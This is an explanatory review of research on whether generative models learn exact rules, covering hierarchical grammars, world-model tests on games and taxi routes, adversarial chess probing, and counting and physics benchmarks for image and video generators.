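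With v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, each string has eight visible symbols and comes from seven expansions (one, then two, then four). There are 16 possible starting symbols and four choices at each expansion, so 16 · 4⁷ = 262,144 strings are valid, out of 4.3 billion possible arrangements. The lowest rule determines which pairs of visible symbols can share a parent, the next determines which pairs of those parents can occur, and the highest applies to the whole string.

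A network can work upwards through these levels. The four pairs that one parent can produce are interchangeable, so they appear in the same surroundings. If the network detects this from their correlations with symbols elsewhere in the string, it can treat all four as one hidden symbol and then look for regularities among the hidden symbols. The correlations become weaker at higher levels. Favero and colleagues calculate their typical size at level ℓ, and the size of chance correlations in a sample of P strings, as

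1/√(v³ · m^(ℓ+2)) and 1/√(v² · m · P)

The real correlations stand out once P is large enough to make the second quantity smaller than the first. The two are equal at

P = v · m^(ℓ+1)

So each higher level needs about m times as many examples as the one below it. In the case above, the formula gives 1,024 strings for the second level and 4,096 for the third.

The papers differ on whether to include the factor v. Favero and colleagues compare their experiments with m^(ℓ+1), but their derivation gives v · m^(ℓ+1), which is also the form in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. The formula without v still shows how the number of strings required grows with m at a fixed v, but here it would give 256 strings, which is 16 times too low.

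The later paper's experiments used the same grammar and support the longer version. Models trained on fewer than 4,096 strings produced valid strings only by copying training strings. With 4,096 or 16,384, they produced valid new strings before memorisation began. A second grammar, with m = 3 and five levels, gives a clearer test. Its highest level should need 729 strings without the factor v and 11,664 with it. A model trained on 1,024 strings learned the lower levels, but its output obeyed the rules of the top two levels only once it started copying.

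The formula doesn't apply to the lowest level, where the training strings only have to include each of the v · m permitted pairs. That takes about 64 strings in the first example, so the step to the second level multiplies the requirement by m², or 16, while each later step multiplies it by m. The formula also indicates when a network starts to follow a rule, and the network may still make mistakes at that point. Favero and colleagues describe generalisation with 4,096 and 16,384 strings as nearly perfect when fewer than 15 per cent of the strings were invalid, which is a high violation rate for an exact rule.

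### Text, photographs and a proof

Favero and colleagues looked for the same order of learning in natural data. They trained a language diffusion model with 165 million parameters on a collection of web pages. After 100 million tokens, it wrote strings of unrelated words. After a billion, it combined nearby words but didn't form coherent sentences, and after ten billion, its text stayed coherent over longer passages. Correlations between distant tokens also grew as training continued. An image model trained on small photographs first matched simple local features of real pictures, such as those in the early layers of an image-recognition network, and later matched the more abstract features in the deeper layers.

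Both results are consistent with the prediction that coherence spreads from small to large scales. They don't show that the models learned any rule exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the rules in web text or photographs. Two distant words can be correlated in the right way on average even if many individual sentences contradict themselves. In the text experiment, the model saw more data only by training longer, so the result doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

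A recent proof supports the idea that deep networks can learn such a grammar one level at a time. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep network can learn to identify the hidden symbol at the top of a complete string from roughly m^L examples, apart from smaller factors. Earlier work conjectured that shallow networks need about m^(s^L). With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, the leading terms are 64 and 65,536.

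The proof is for a classifier that receives the correct top symbol with every training string, whereas a generative model has to infer all hidden symbols from the strings alone. The network's layers match the levels of the grammar, and training completes each layer before moving to the next. Ren and colleagues also assume that blocks with different parents give measurably different clues about the top symbol. Parity violates this kind of assumption because an incomplete group gives no clue.

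### Fitting the examples or fitting the distribution

*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* proves that a diffusion model cannot keep reducing its training loss without harm unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. In ordinary regression, by contrast, a large network can fit every training example perfectly, including random errors in the data, and still predict new cases well. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

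At each noise level, a network could match either of two scores. The score of the training set points towards the training pictures, while the score of the full distribution points towards all the pictures that could occur. Suppose the two scores differ by a distance D for some noisy picture. The sum of the network's squared errors is smallest when its output is halfway between them. Each squared error is then D²/4, so the sum is always at least D²/2. At low noise, D becomes very large, so a network close to one score must be far from the other.

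Regression allows more freedom than diffusion training because its examples fix the function only at certain points, and a well-behaved function can often pass through all of them. Diffusion training adds noise to every example, so it also fixes the function in the space around them. For a linear network with fewer examples than dimensions, regression has infinitely many perfect solutions, some of which generalise well, whereas the denoising loss at a given noise level has one best solution, which is specific to the training set.

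For a common weighting of the noise levels, the theorem says that both errors can be small only if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−d′/2)

Here d is the number of values in a picture, d′ is roughly the number of independent ways in which pictures can vary, and σ is the lowest noise level. The formula holds only when σ is small enough. For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072. One common choice of where to stop removing noise corresponds to σ ≈ 0.0045, so the expression in brackets is about 2 and the formula requires less than one example. The theorem shows how the conflict grows as noise goes to zero, but its numerical bound is uninformative in a case like this.

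It also places no useful limit on the parity pictures, because they form a finite set, which makes d′ zero and the bound one example. The evidence for a conflict there comes from the training runs, in which the networks became worse at cleaning up new valid pictures once they started to memorise.

The paper shows the conflict more directly by comparing U-Nets of different widths after long training on a set of small photographs. The narrowest produced poor images, those in the middle produced good new ones, and the widest reproduced the training set. The error on new photographs therefore fell and then rose with width, but early stopping prevented the rise. Using a single network for many noise levels also limited overfitting, because the network could not fit each level separately.

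A model that fits its training set too closely covers fewer of the valid outputs, but it does not produce invalid ones more often. The rise in error with size is therefore evidence against using very large networks without early stopping, but it does not show that larger networks break rules more often.

### Which rules came within reach

Scale helped most with rules that give a network something to learn from before it has learned the whole rule. Counting rules were easy at every size tested. The grammar's higher levels became learnable with more strings, and the number needed multiplies with each level but grows only as a power of the string's length. Parity over groups of six was a borderline case, in which more pictures gave the network time to find the rule but did not guarantee that it would. No network that Wang and colleagues tried learned parity over groups of nine or more, although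 this may partly reflect the length and settings of their training.

The shadow-length results of Han and colleagues fit neither pattern. The sun's position and the shadow's length are strongly correlated, so a network doesn't have to search for the connection, yet scaling up hardly improved what their network learned. Memorisation probably isn't the reason, because their longest run made 4,000 passes through the data, whereas the DiT trained on parity pictures began to copy only after nearly 30,000. Longer training might still produce a sudden improvement, since the parity rule for groups of four was learned only after about 6,000 passes, but the two experiments differ too much for a firm comparison. A more likely cause is that small errors in length add little to the loss, and adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't increase their share of it.

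## Can a sequence model predict well with the wrong rules?

A program can check exactly whether a chess move or a turn at a street corner is legal, whereas a shadow's length has to be measured, which can introduce errors. Studies of sequence models therefore often report the share of predicted next moves that are legal. But this share can be close to 100 per cent even for a model that has learned nothing about the game.

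### A guess that is almost always legal

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full. Getting four in a row has no effect. A move is a column number, and it is legal if that column still has room. The state of the game is the number of discs in each column.

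Consider a model that ignores all earlier moves and gives every column a probability of one seventh. Each column can hold anything from 0 to n discs, so a given column is full in 1/(n + 1) of all possible states. All seven columns have room in a fraction

(n/(n + 1))⁷

of the states. With the usual six rows this is 34 per cent, but with 1,000 rows it is 99.3 per cent, and in those states the model cannot make an illegal move.

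A complete game with 1,000 rows has 7,000 moves, and the model would usually make more than 6,500 of them before it chose a full column. But to finish a game without an illegal move, it would have to choose every column exactly 1,000 times, which would happen in about one game in 94 billion. The share of legal next moves is an average over all positions, so the few positions where the count matters barely affect it.

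Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the complete rules if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence. The example shows that the result doesn't hold for models that are right almost every time.

### Comparing whole continuations

Suppose two six-row boards differ only in the first column, which holds two discs on board A and three on board B. If every column has room on both boards, the legal next moves are the same. Four more discs in the first column are legal on A, but on B the fourth is illegal. A test therefore has to cover at least four moves to show whether a model distinguishes the boards.

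Cumulative Connect-4 is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next token determine the next state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues define the *boundary* between two states as the set of such continuations that end at the first token that makes them illegal from one of the states. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the boundary continuations are 4 to 30 moves long, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards.

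They use this idea in two tests:

- **Compression.** Two different sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. The score is the share of cases in which the test finds no difference.
- **Distinction.** Two sequences lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after the first sequence but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really separates the two states.

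Trained networks give almost every token some positive probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed only if its probability is above 1 per cent. The Connect-4 model that guesses at random allows every token after every sequence, so its compression score is perfect, but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models of street directions. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan in 2014 and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contains the start, the destination, a compass direction for each step and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states.

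The first of the three training sets contains 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contains 31 million routes that are shortest once random delays are added to each street to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. The transformer trained on the first set has 89 million parameters, and those trained on the other two have 1.5 billion each.

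| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages are rounded, and no model was perfect. The first model also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting points and destinations. In all three models, a linear function of the network's internal state identified the current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time.

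The first two models' low scores partly reflect their training data. The tests begin with random walks and count every turn into an existing street as legal, but the shortest routes used for training contain no turns in the wrong direction. A model that matched those routes perfectly would give such turns no probability, so it would also score badly. The low scores therefore show that the models didn't learn the street map, but they don't show that the models learned their training data poorly.

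This explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on random walks. In its training data, the probabilities for the rest of a walk depend only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far. The two sequences in each compression test have the same length, so an exact model would make the same predictions for both and score 1.

However, the score of 0.50 means that half of the pairs failed, not that half of the model's predictions were wrong. Vafa and colleagues drew 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a pair failed if any turn's probability was above the 1 per cent threshold after one sequence and below it after the other. If a continuation has 50 turns on average, each pair involves 1,500 comparisons, and one disagreement in about 2,200 turns is enough for half of the pairs to fail. The score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller run with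 a threshold of 0.01 per cent, compression rose to 0.79 while distinction recall fell only to 0.97.

To see what the errors looked like, they drew the street map that each model's routes implied. The drawing program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one, choosing the street that made the longest stretch of the remaining route possible. The map from the random-walk model had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that crossed over several blocks like flyovers.

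For comparison, the researchers also mapped correct routes after changing a random turn in some of them, so that the share of faulty routes matched the model's. This map was much closer to the real one, so isolated errors don't explain the model's map. But a model that loses track of its position may give a series of wrong directions, which the program would also draw as false streets. The model's map therefore shows that its routes are inconsistent with the real streets, but not that the network contains this particular false map.

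The wrong rules caused practical problems when Vafa and colleagues forced the models off their chosen routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue. A legal route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Legal routes, shortest-route model | Legal routes, random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
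| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 39 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of them include one. The share of legal routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that the first model failed on most routes with a detour. The test of next-turn predictions, where the model was near-perfect, could not show this because it used new routes of the same kind as the training routes, with no detours.

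### Othello and the variety of the training games

A model can also do well on the same tests. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both played legal games when no one intervened.

The championship model scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of the models' own choices, only 5 per cent of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97 per cent of the synthetic model's. So training on the next-token loss can teach a transformer the rules of a game very closely.

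Championship players avoid bad moves even when they are legal, so their games contain little evidence that those moves are allowed. The taxi results also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. There were ten times as many routes with delays as plain shortest routes, and the network was much larger, yet the scores were no better overall. The comparison isn't perfect, because there were three times as many random walks as routes with delays.

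Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But in 79 per cent of cases where two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it accepted some further statement after one set and rejected the same statement after the other. The models had to reason in words, so a model could understand both sets of clues and still fail because of a slip in reasoning.

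### Chess opponents that look for mistakes

The results of these tests depend on the threshold for counting a token as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026) avoids the threshold by checking only the move a model would play. A sound model never follows a legal sequence with an invalid move, so a single counterexample disproves soundness. Balogh and Jelasity searched for counterexamples in chess, using opponents that played only legal moves.

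The experiment used 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, trained on six collections of games with four training objectives. Three collections contained random legal games, and the other three contained games by human players or chess programs. One objective was the ordinary next-token loss. Another trained the model to give equal probability to every legal next token, not just to predict the move played in the game. The other two were these same objectives with a second output added, a linear readout of the piece on every square.

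On new games, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then played 1,000 games against each model. Every game began with ten moves from a training game. The opponent then played White, and the model replied with its most probable moves. The results below are for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games.

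| How the opponent chose among its legal moves | Games with an error |
|---|---|
| The move the model itself rated most probable | 17% |
| The move the model rated least probable | 52% |
| The move that caused the largest error in the board readout | 54% |
| A random move | 67% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most probable | 97% |

The 17 per cent figure is roughly what we would expect from the model's ordinary accuracy. This model chose an illegal move 0.14 per cent of the time on new games. At that rate, about 13 per cent of games would contain an illegal move if they lasted 97 moves, the average length in its training set. The strongest opponent looked only one move ahead, yet it raised the share of games with an illegal move to 97 per cent. The errors are therefore concentrated in certain positions, which a player can reach deliberately.

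These errors included illegal moves, which the model made in about 45 per cent of the games, and false endings, where it wrongly ended the game, in about 50 per cent (the two figures add up to slightly less than the total). A false ending also breaks the rules, since every game in this training set ended by checkmate or a rule-based draw. But a model could be good at choosing legal moves and still fail to identify the end of a game.

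The model trained on 16 million human games appeared much safer, with errors in about 39 per cent of games against the strongest opponent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it tended to steer games towards familiar positions, so they replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The error rate against the same opponent rose to 67 per cent after 20 random moves and 86 per cent after 60, so the low rate had depended on openings like those in the training data.

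With 10 million random games, models trained on all legal moves lasted 81 moves on average against the strongest opponent, compared with 52 for the next-token model, but they still erred in 99 per cent of games. Many models became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. The rules of chess hardly depend on the number of moves played, so this suggests the models relied on something other than the position.

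When Balogh and Jelasity trained the board readout together with the model on 10 million random games, the readout identified nearly every square correctly on new games, but the strongest opponent still succeeded in 98 per cent of games. Of the illegal moves this model made against the opponent that tried to confuse the readout, only 5 per cent would have been legal on the board the readout produced. In the other cases, that board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway.

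They conclude that the readout has little causal connection with the model's moves. But the readout uses only the network's last layer, and earlier layers might use information about the board in ways this test doesn't detect. Some previous studies of Othello and chess models found that changing the internal representation of the board changed the predicted moves.

### Predicting orbits without forces

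People also use rules to answer new kinds of questions. Kepler's laws describe the planets' orbits as ellipses, while Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits could make a similar step from orbits to forces.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, and the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. On new systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. But the planets' average distances from their sun were up to 42 times the Earth's, so an R² of 0.9999 would still allow a typical error of nearly a fifth of the distance between the Earth and the Sun. The score alone therefore doesn't show that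 the network learned the orbits exactly.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own Solar System, then had it predict the rest. The predicted forces were poor. A simple method that looked up the most similar known points did well with the same amount of data, but it received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

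They then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a search program to find a formula that matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended only on a mass, through the cosine of a cosine. When the program received predictions from a model with access to the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

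The five formulas are weaker evidence than they appear for Vafa and colleagues' claim that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. When predictions are poor, a search can settle on a different formula for each sample even if the network makes the same kind of mistake every time. The force is also proportional to the planet's mass, which the network could hardly work out from the positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit.

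The test on our Solar System avoids the problem of the unknown mass, because Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also repeated the main experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion, and the search again produced a wrong formula. So the network failed to turn what it had learned about orbits into forces, at least with this kind of further training. Earlier work recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but it used a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

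They found a similar failure in Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a model on 100 labelled examples and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences that led to the same board. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made this transformer more likely to rely on the board in a new task.

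This result can be consistent with the success of the synthetic Othello model, because the earlier test measured which moves a model allows, while this one measured what a model learns from a few new examples. A model could track the board well enough to choose legal moves without using the board for anything else.

When Vafa and colleagues trained another network to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it reported still matched those on the true one. A likely reason is that the next-token loss rewards information about a position only if it helps to predict moves, and a difference that matters only many moves later has little influence on training. The two boards in the Connect-4 example differ in this way.

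### Remembering one bit

An older experiment reduced the state to a single bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on strings of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, and "ignore" does nothing. The bit after "read" must equal the last one written, so the model only has to find that earlier bit and copy it. For example, "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read 0" is correct.

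The training strings had 256 instructions, of which about 80 per cent were "ignore" and the rest were split equally between "write" and "read". Transformers seemed to learn the task perfectly when Liu and colleagues tested them on new strings of this kind. The researchers then used strings in which 98 per cent of the instructions were "ignore", which makes long gaps between "write" instructions much more common. The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no "write" rises from about 1 in 38,000 in the training strings to 37 per cent in these.

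The transformers made rare, irregular errors on these strings. Distance can't be the only cause, because they also made errors when only 10 per cent of the instructions were "ignore" and the last "write" was usually close. The error rate varied between training runs and even within a single run. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory forward from token to token, made no errors in any of 100 runs, even with a twentieth of the training examples.

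A small transformer can represent the rule, so the errors come from the solution that training produces. Liu and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer look up earlier tokens, spreads its weight over many positions, so in a long string the right position may get too little. If training makes attention sharper, most of the weight can instead go to the wrong "write".

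They trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes and settings. Some changes reduced the errors by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably removed them. Adding strings with very many or very few "ignore" instructions to the training set helped most, but only 6 of 25 runs then had no errors in the tests. As in the taxi and Othello experiments, more varied examples helped more than extra examples of the same kind.

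Later work points to the same weakness. The 2026 proof by Veličković and colleagues about copying long strings also relies on one bit having little influence on a transformer's output when the input is long. In one of their 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on a task in which an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions. All five predicted only legal steps. But when the positions were given arbitrary labels, as in the Othello test, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike, compared with 0.78 for the LSTM.

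### Does a good predictor need the true rules?

If a model allows exactly the legal moves after every legal sequence, its behaviour is correct however it works inside, even if it is just an enormous lookup table. By this standard, a model with the wrong rules must fail on some sequences, but this matters in practice only if someone uses the model on them. The shortest-route model is adequate for a driver who always follows its directions, but not for one who sometimes misses a turn.

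It is difficult to keep a model on familiar sequences because other people affect its input. A chess opponent may choose a strange opening without meaning to cause an error. Random moves alone exposed errors in 67 per cent of games for the model trained on 10 million random games. A good average also doesn't show how quickly performance will fall when conditions change. The shortest-route model's share of legal routes fell from 99 to 8 per cent when one turn in ten was a detour, while the random-walk model was unaffected.

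Li and colleagues, who define a world model by a network's internals, argue that these debates are often about whether good performance will continue outside the test conditions, rather than about accuracy itself. An accurate readout of the board does not settle this. They recommend changing the internal representation to see whether the output changes with it, a test that the chess results also suggest is needed. They also require that the same simple readout fail when applied directly to the input, because if it worked there, the network may have contributed nothing.

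The orbit experiment shows that "the true rules" can also be ambiguous. The simulated planets don't attract one another, so each follows an exact ellipse, and a network that had learned Kepler's laws would have learned nothing false about these data. It could predict every position correctly and still be unable to give the forces. It would also make errors in a system where the planets noticeably disturb each other's orbits, and no test on the simulated systems could reveal those errors.

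## Do the systems in use still miss exact relations?

The chess, taxi and orbit models each learned from one narrow kind of data. Commercial image and video generators train on much larger and more varied collections, so they might follow rules that small networks miss. Much of the evidence about them consists of striking examples. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a human evaluation of generated and edited pictures, shows pie charts whose percentages don't add up to 100, receipts with the wrong total, and edited scenes that lack the necessary shadows or reflections. Unreadable lettering persisted in nearly every kind of text-heavy picture. The discussion of these errors gives no rates, so the same examples could come from a generator that makes a mistake in every second picture or from one that makes a mistake once in 10,000. Distinguishing between them requires a count of failures in a fixed sample.

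### Counting objects

Counting is one of the easiest rules to test, because the prompt gives the exact number. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) compared five commercial systems, two open models and two specialised counting methods, using a benchmark they wrote of 640,000 prompts for between 1 and 100 objects from 1,600 categories. Performance fell sharply as the requested number rose, and all nine did poorly above 50.

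They explain part of the decline with a model in which objects compete for a limited number of places in the picture. In the simplest version, there are R places and the generator puts each of n objects into one of them at random. Any two objects land in the same place with probability 1/R and then merge into one, so the picture falls short by about

n(n − 1) / (2R)

objects. With 200 places, the shortfall is about 0.2 for a request of 10 objects and about 2 for a request of 30. A regular grid avoids such collisions, and asking for a grid did help more than any other layout. Wadhwa and colleagues add that this doesn't prove collisions are the only cause.

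In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), people counted the objects in pictures made by Qwen-Image, an open image generator. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, larger requests usually produced more objects (an order score of 0.70), but only 21 per cent of the pictures had the exact number requested. The model has learned the approximate rule, that a larger number means more objects, much better than the exact rule, that the number of objects should match the request.

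About a third of these pictures showed a complete grid, with equal rows and no gaps. People counted the requested number of objects in 37 per cent of the grids and in 13 per cent of the other pictures. A complete grid with at least two rows and two columns can't hold 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29 objects, so a generator that relies on grids will get those requests wrong. The small diffusion models that Wang and colleagues trained learned an exact counting rule quickly, but their pictures were always a grid of 36 cells, whereas Qwen-Image also has to position each object.

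These rates depend on whether people or software count the objects. SAM 3, a network that finds and outlines objects, matched people's counts exactly on only 55 per cent of Qwen-Image's pictures and missed 2.5 objects on average. Wadhwa and colleagues report that a study of 14,400 images supports their automatic evaluation for counts up to 50. Both findings can hold, because automatic counts that are off by a few objects can still rank generators correctly. However, a correct violation rate requires accurate counts.

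A counter's mistakes can also hide errors in the images. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) audits automatic counters on 2,280 images. It does not tell the counters the requested number, and it instructs them not to guess from an object's typical shape. Without such precautions, a counter might report eight legs for a spider with seven because spiders usually have eight.

### Perspective, mirrors and shadows

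Perspective in generated pictures looks mostly right to people. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), human ratings of six image generators ranged from 5.56 to 8.61, and most of the systems drew convincing railway tracks, streets and libraries. Sarkar and colleagues found in 2024 that diffusion models systematically misplace shadows and vanishing points. The two studies tested different models and also applied different standards. Viewers notice whether the rails draw together in the distance, but few would check the exact rule, which is that the images of parallel lines meet in a single point if extended.

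Special training has improved the mirror reflections that models generate. *MirrorVerse* (2025) shows an example in which an earlier model turned a chair the wrong way in its reflection, while a model trained on examples made for the task got it right. The paper's scores measure how closely the pixels match a correct image, using the best of four attempts for each prompt, so they don't measure how often the model gets a reflection wrong.

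Measurements of this kind of geometry now exist for video. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight video generators a first frame and a description of an experiment. There were 40 experiments and four clips per generator for each, or 1,280 clips in total. A program tracked the objects, measured lengths, angles or times, and compared them with the physical law. It converted most errors e into scores with

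score = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)

where a is the error that earns half marks. For two pendulums of different lengths, a is 0.2, so a 20 per cent error scores 0.5 and a 1 per cent error scores 0.95. The final mark, out of 100, is 85 per cent physics and 15 per cent visual consistency, and the physics counts only if the clip is consistent enough. Computer-drawn clips of correct physics averaged 97.5 for physics, so the measurements work at least on clean animations.

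| Experiment | Exact relation | Best generator | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | The liquid stands equally high in all of them | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Moving rod with marks | The cross-ratio, a ratio of distances between four points, stays fixed | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| Two pendulums | Squared periods are in proportion to the lengths | 67.1 | 48.0 |
| Shadows | Rays from the light through the objects to their shadows start at one point | 69.6 | 35.7 |
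| Mirror | Light leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 34.5 | 26.6 |

The connected-vessels task is close to solved. On the mirror task, two generators scored about 96, while the others scored below 50, often because they drew no reflected ray. The shadow rule, which is similar to the one in Han and colleagues' pole pictures, remains difficult for all eight generators.

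Free fall is the clearest case of clips that look convincing but have the wrong numbers. Every clip was visually consistent enough for its physics to count toward the mark, and consistency alone contributed 12 to 15 points. The average of 26.6 therefore corresponds to only 14 to 17 out of 100 for the physics. The best overall mark was 57.76, for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. These marks can't be read as violation rates, because the formula gives partial credit for large errors and the tolerance differs between experiments.

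### How fast do generated balls fall?

An earlier study measured falls directly. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six video generators a picture of a ball at a known height h, between half a metre and four metres, and timed the fall. They used 75 scenes and repeated each with four random starts. A ball that takes time t to land has an effective gravity of

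g = 2h / t²

On Earth, g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The generators' average g ranged from 1.51 to 2.27, close to gravity on the Moon. At g = 2, a two-metre drop takes about 1.4 seconds instead of 0.64.

Slow falls in generated videos don't necessarily break a rule of the training data. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that one cause is slow-motion footage in video collections, where a ball appears to fall under weak gravity. Many training clips may therefore not show an Earth-like g, so it may not be an exact rule of the data. Distances are also uncertain because a generated scene has no definite scale. Thozhiyoor and colleagues note that Kang and colleagues (2024), who trained two-dimensional video models from scratch in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, did not separate the physical law from this ambiguity of scale either.

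A wrong time scale doesn't fully explain the errors, because they remain after correcting each generator by a single factor. Thozhiyoor and colleagues estimated this factor from 30 scenes and applied it to the other 45. The average values of g came close to 9.81 m/s² or overshot it, but individual clips still varied widely, from 1.3 to 29 m/s² for Google's Veo 3.

They then tested a relation that holds at any playback speed and scale. Two identical balls start together at heights h₁ and h₂. Each height equals ½gt², so dividing one equation by the other removes g and the units:

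h₁ / h₂ = t₁² / t₂²

The two balls should also take the same time to fall the same distance. In 50 scenes with Veo 3, the upper ball took an average of 6.7 frames longer than the lower one (0.28 seconds at 24 frames per second). In individual clips, the difference ranged from 42 frames less to 28 frames more. The other models had smaller average differences, partly because opposite errors cancelled out.

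This is strong evidence against a consistent law of fall in these clips. However, in some of the worst clips, the upper ball had barely moved when the lower one landed, so the generator may have released the balls one after the other. Such a clip would not match the prompt, but each ball could still fall correctly. Fitting a curve to each ball's path from its own moment of release would separate errors in release timing from errors in the fall itself.

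Further training on 100 clips of single falling balls raised the average g in videos from the smaller Wan model, an open video generator, from 1.81 to 6.43, and reduced the average lag between two balls from about four frames to one. The network could therefore represent faster and more uniform falls. But even after training aimed at this one law, g still ranged from 1.2 to 16.6, so the typical fall improved but precision did not.

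### What the physics scores measure

The same group extended the two-object idea to eight kinds of motion. For Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, the starting material was 401 filmed scenes, which edited backgrounds brought to 529. Six generators continued the first frame of each. In most tests, the law requires two measured quantities F₁ and F₂ to be equal, and the score is

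S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

A difference of 10 per cent gives S = 0.95. The best of the six generators, a Wan model with 14 billion parameters, averaged 0.42, although all six scored around 0.8 on a common test of visual quality.

A score of 0.42 is too low to result from small errors. If F₁ and F₂ were independent and uniformly distributed between zero and the same maximum, S would average 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.61. Two of the eight tests, for projectiles and for blocks pushed by a ball, depend only on which object travels farther. Random results would pass these about half the time, but no generator passed more than 7 per cent of the block tests. Many clips must therefore have scored zero or nearly zero, perhaps because the ball never reached the block. *PhysicsMind* (2026) found similarly large failures when seven video generators had to show objects in balance, and the generated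 regions barely overlapped the correct ones. Scores this low mostly reflect missed events, which are failures of a coarse rule.

Other tests are too lenient to detect near misses. For gravity, *PhyGround* (2026) asked raters of its 2,000 clips to check that unsupported objects fall, thrown ones follow a curve and poured liquids descend. A ball falling at a fifth of the normal rate would pass. Automatic judges have trouble even with larger errors. In *Principia*, the best of four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or video, told correct from incorrect physics in about two thirds of scenes, compared with half for guessing. *MMGR* (2025) uses such a model to judge physical common sense, so its percentages for Sora 2 and Veo 3 are not measured violation rates. Human judgements are also imprecise. When annotators compared clips for Gao and colleagues, their orderings,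 including ties, matched in only 57 per cent of pairs.

Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark from 2025, instead compares generated clips with recordings of 66 real experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. The score measures how closely a clip matches the real footage in where, when and how strongly the picture changes, relative to how much the two real recordings differ. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. Better prompts, cleaner recordings and a revised score changed the ranking of six generators considerably. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.46, which corresponds to about four of the 15 pairs of generators swapping order. Small differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which generator follows physics better.

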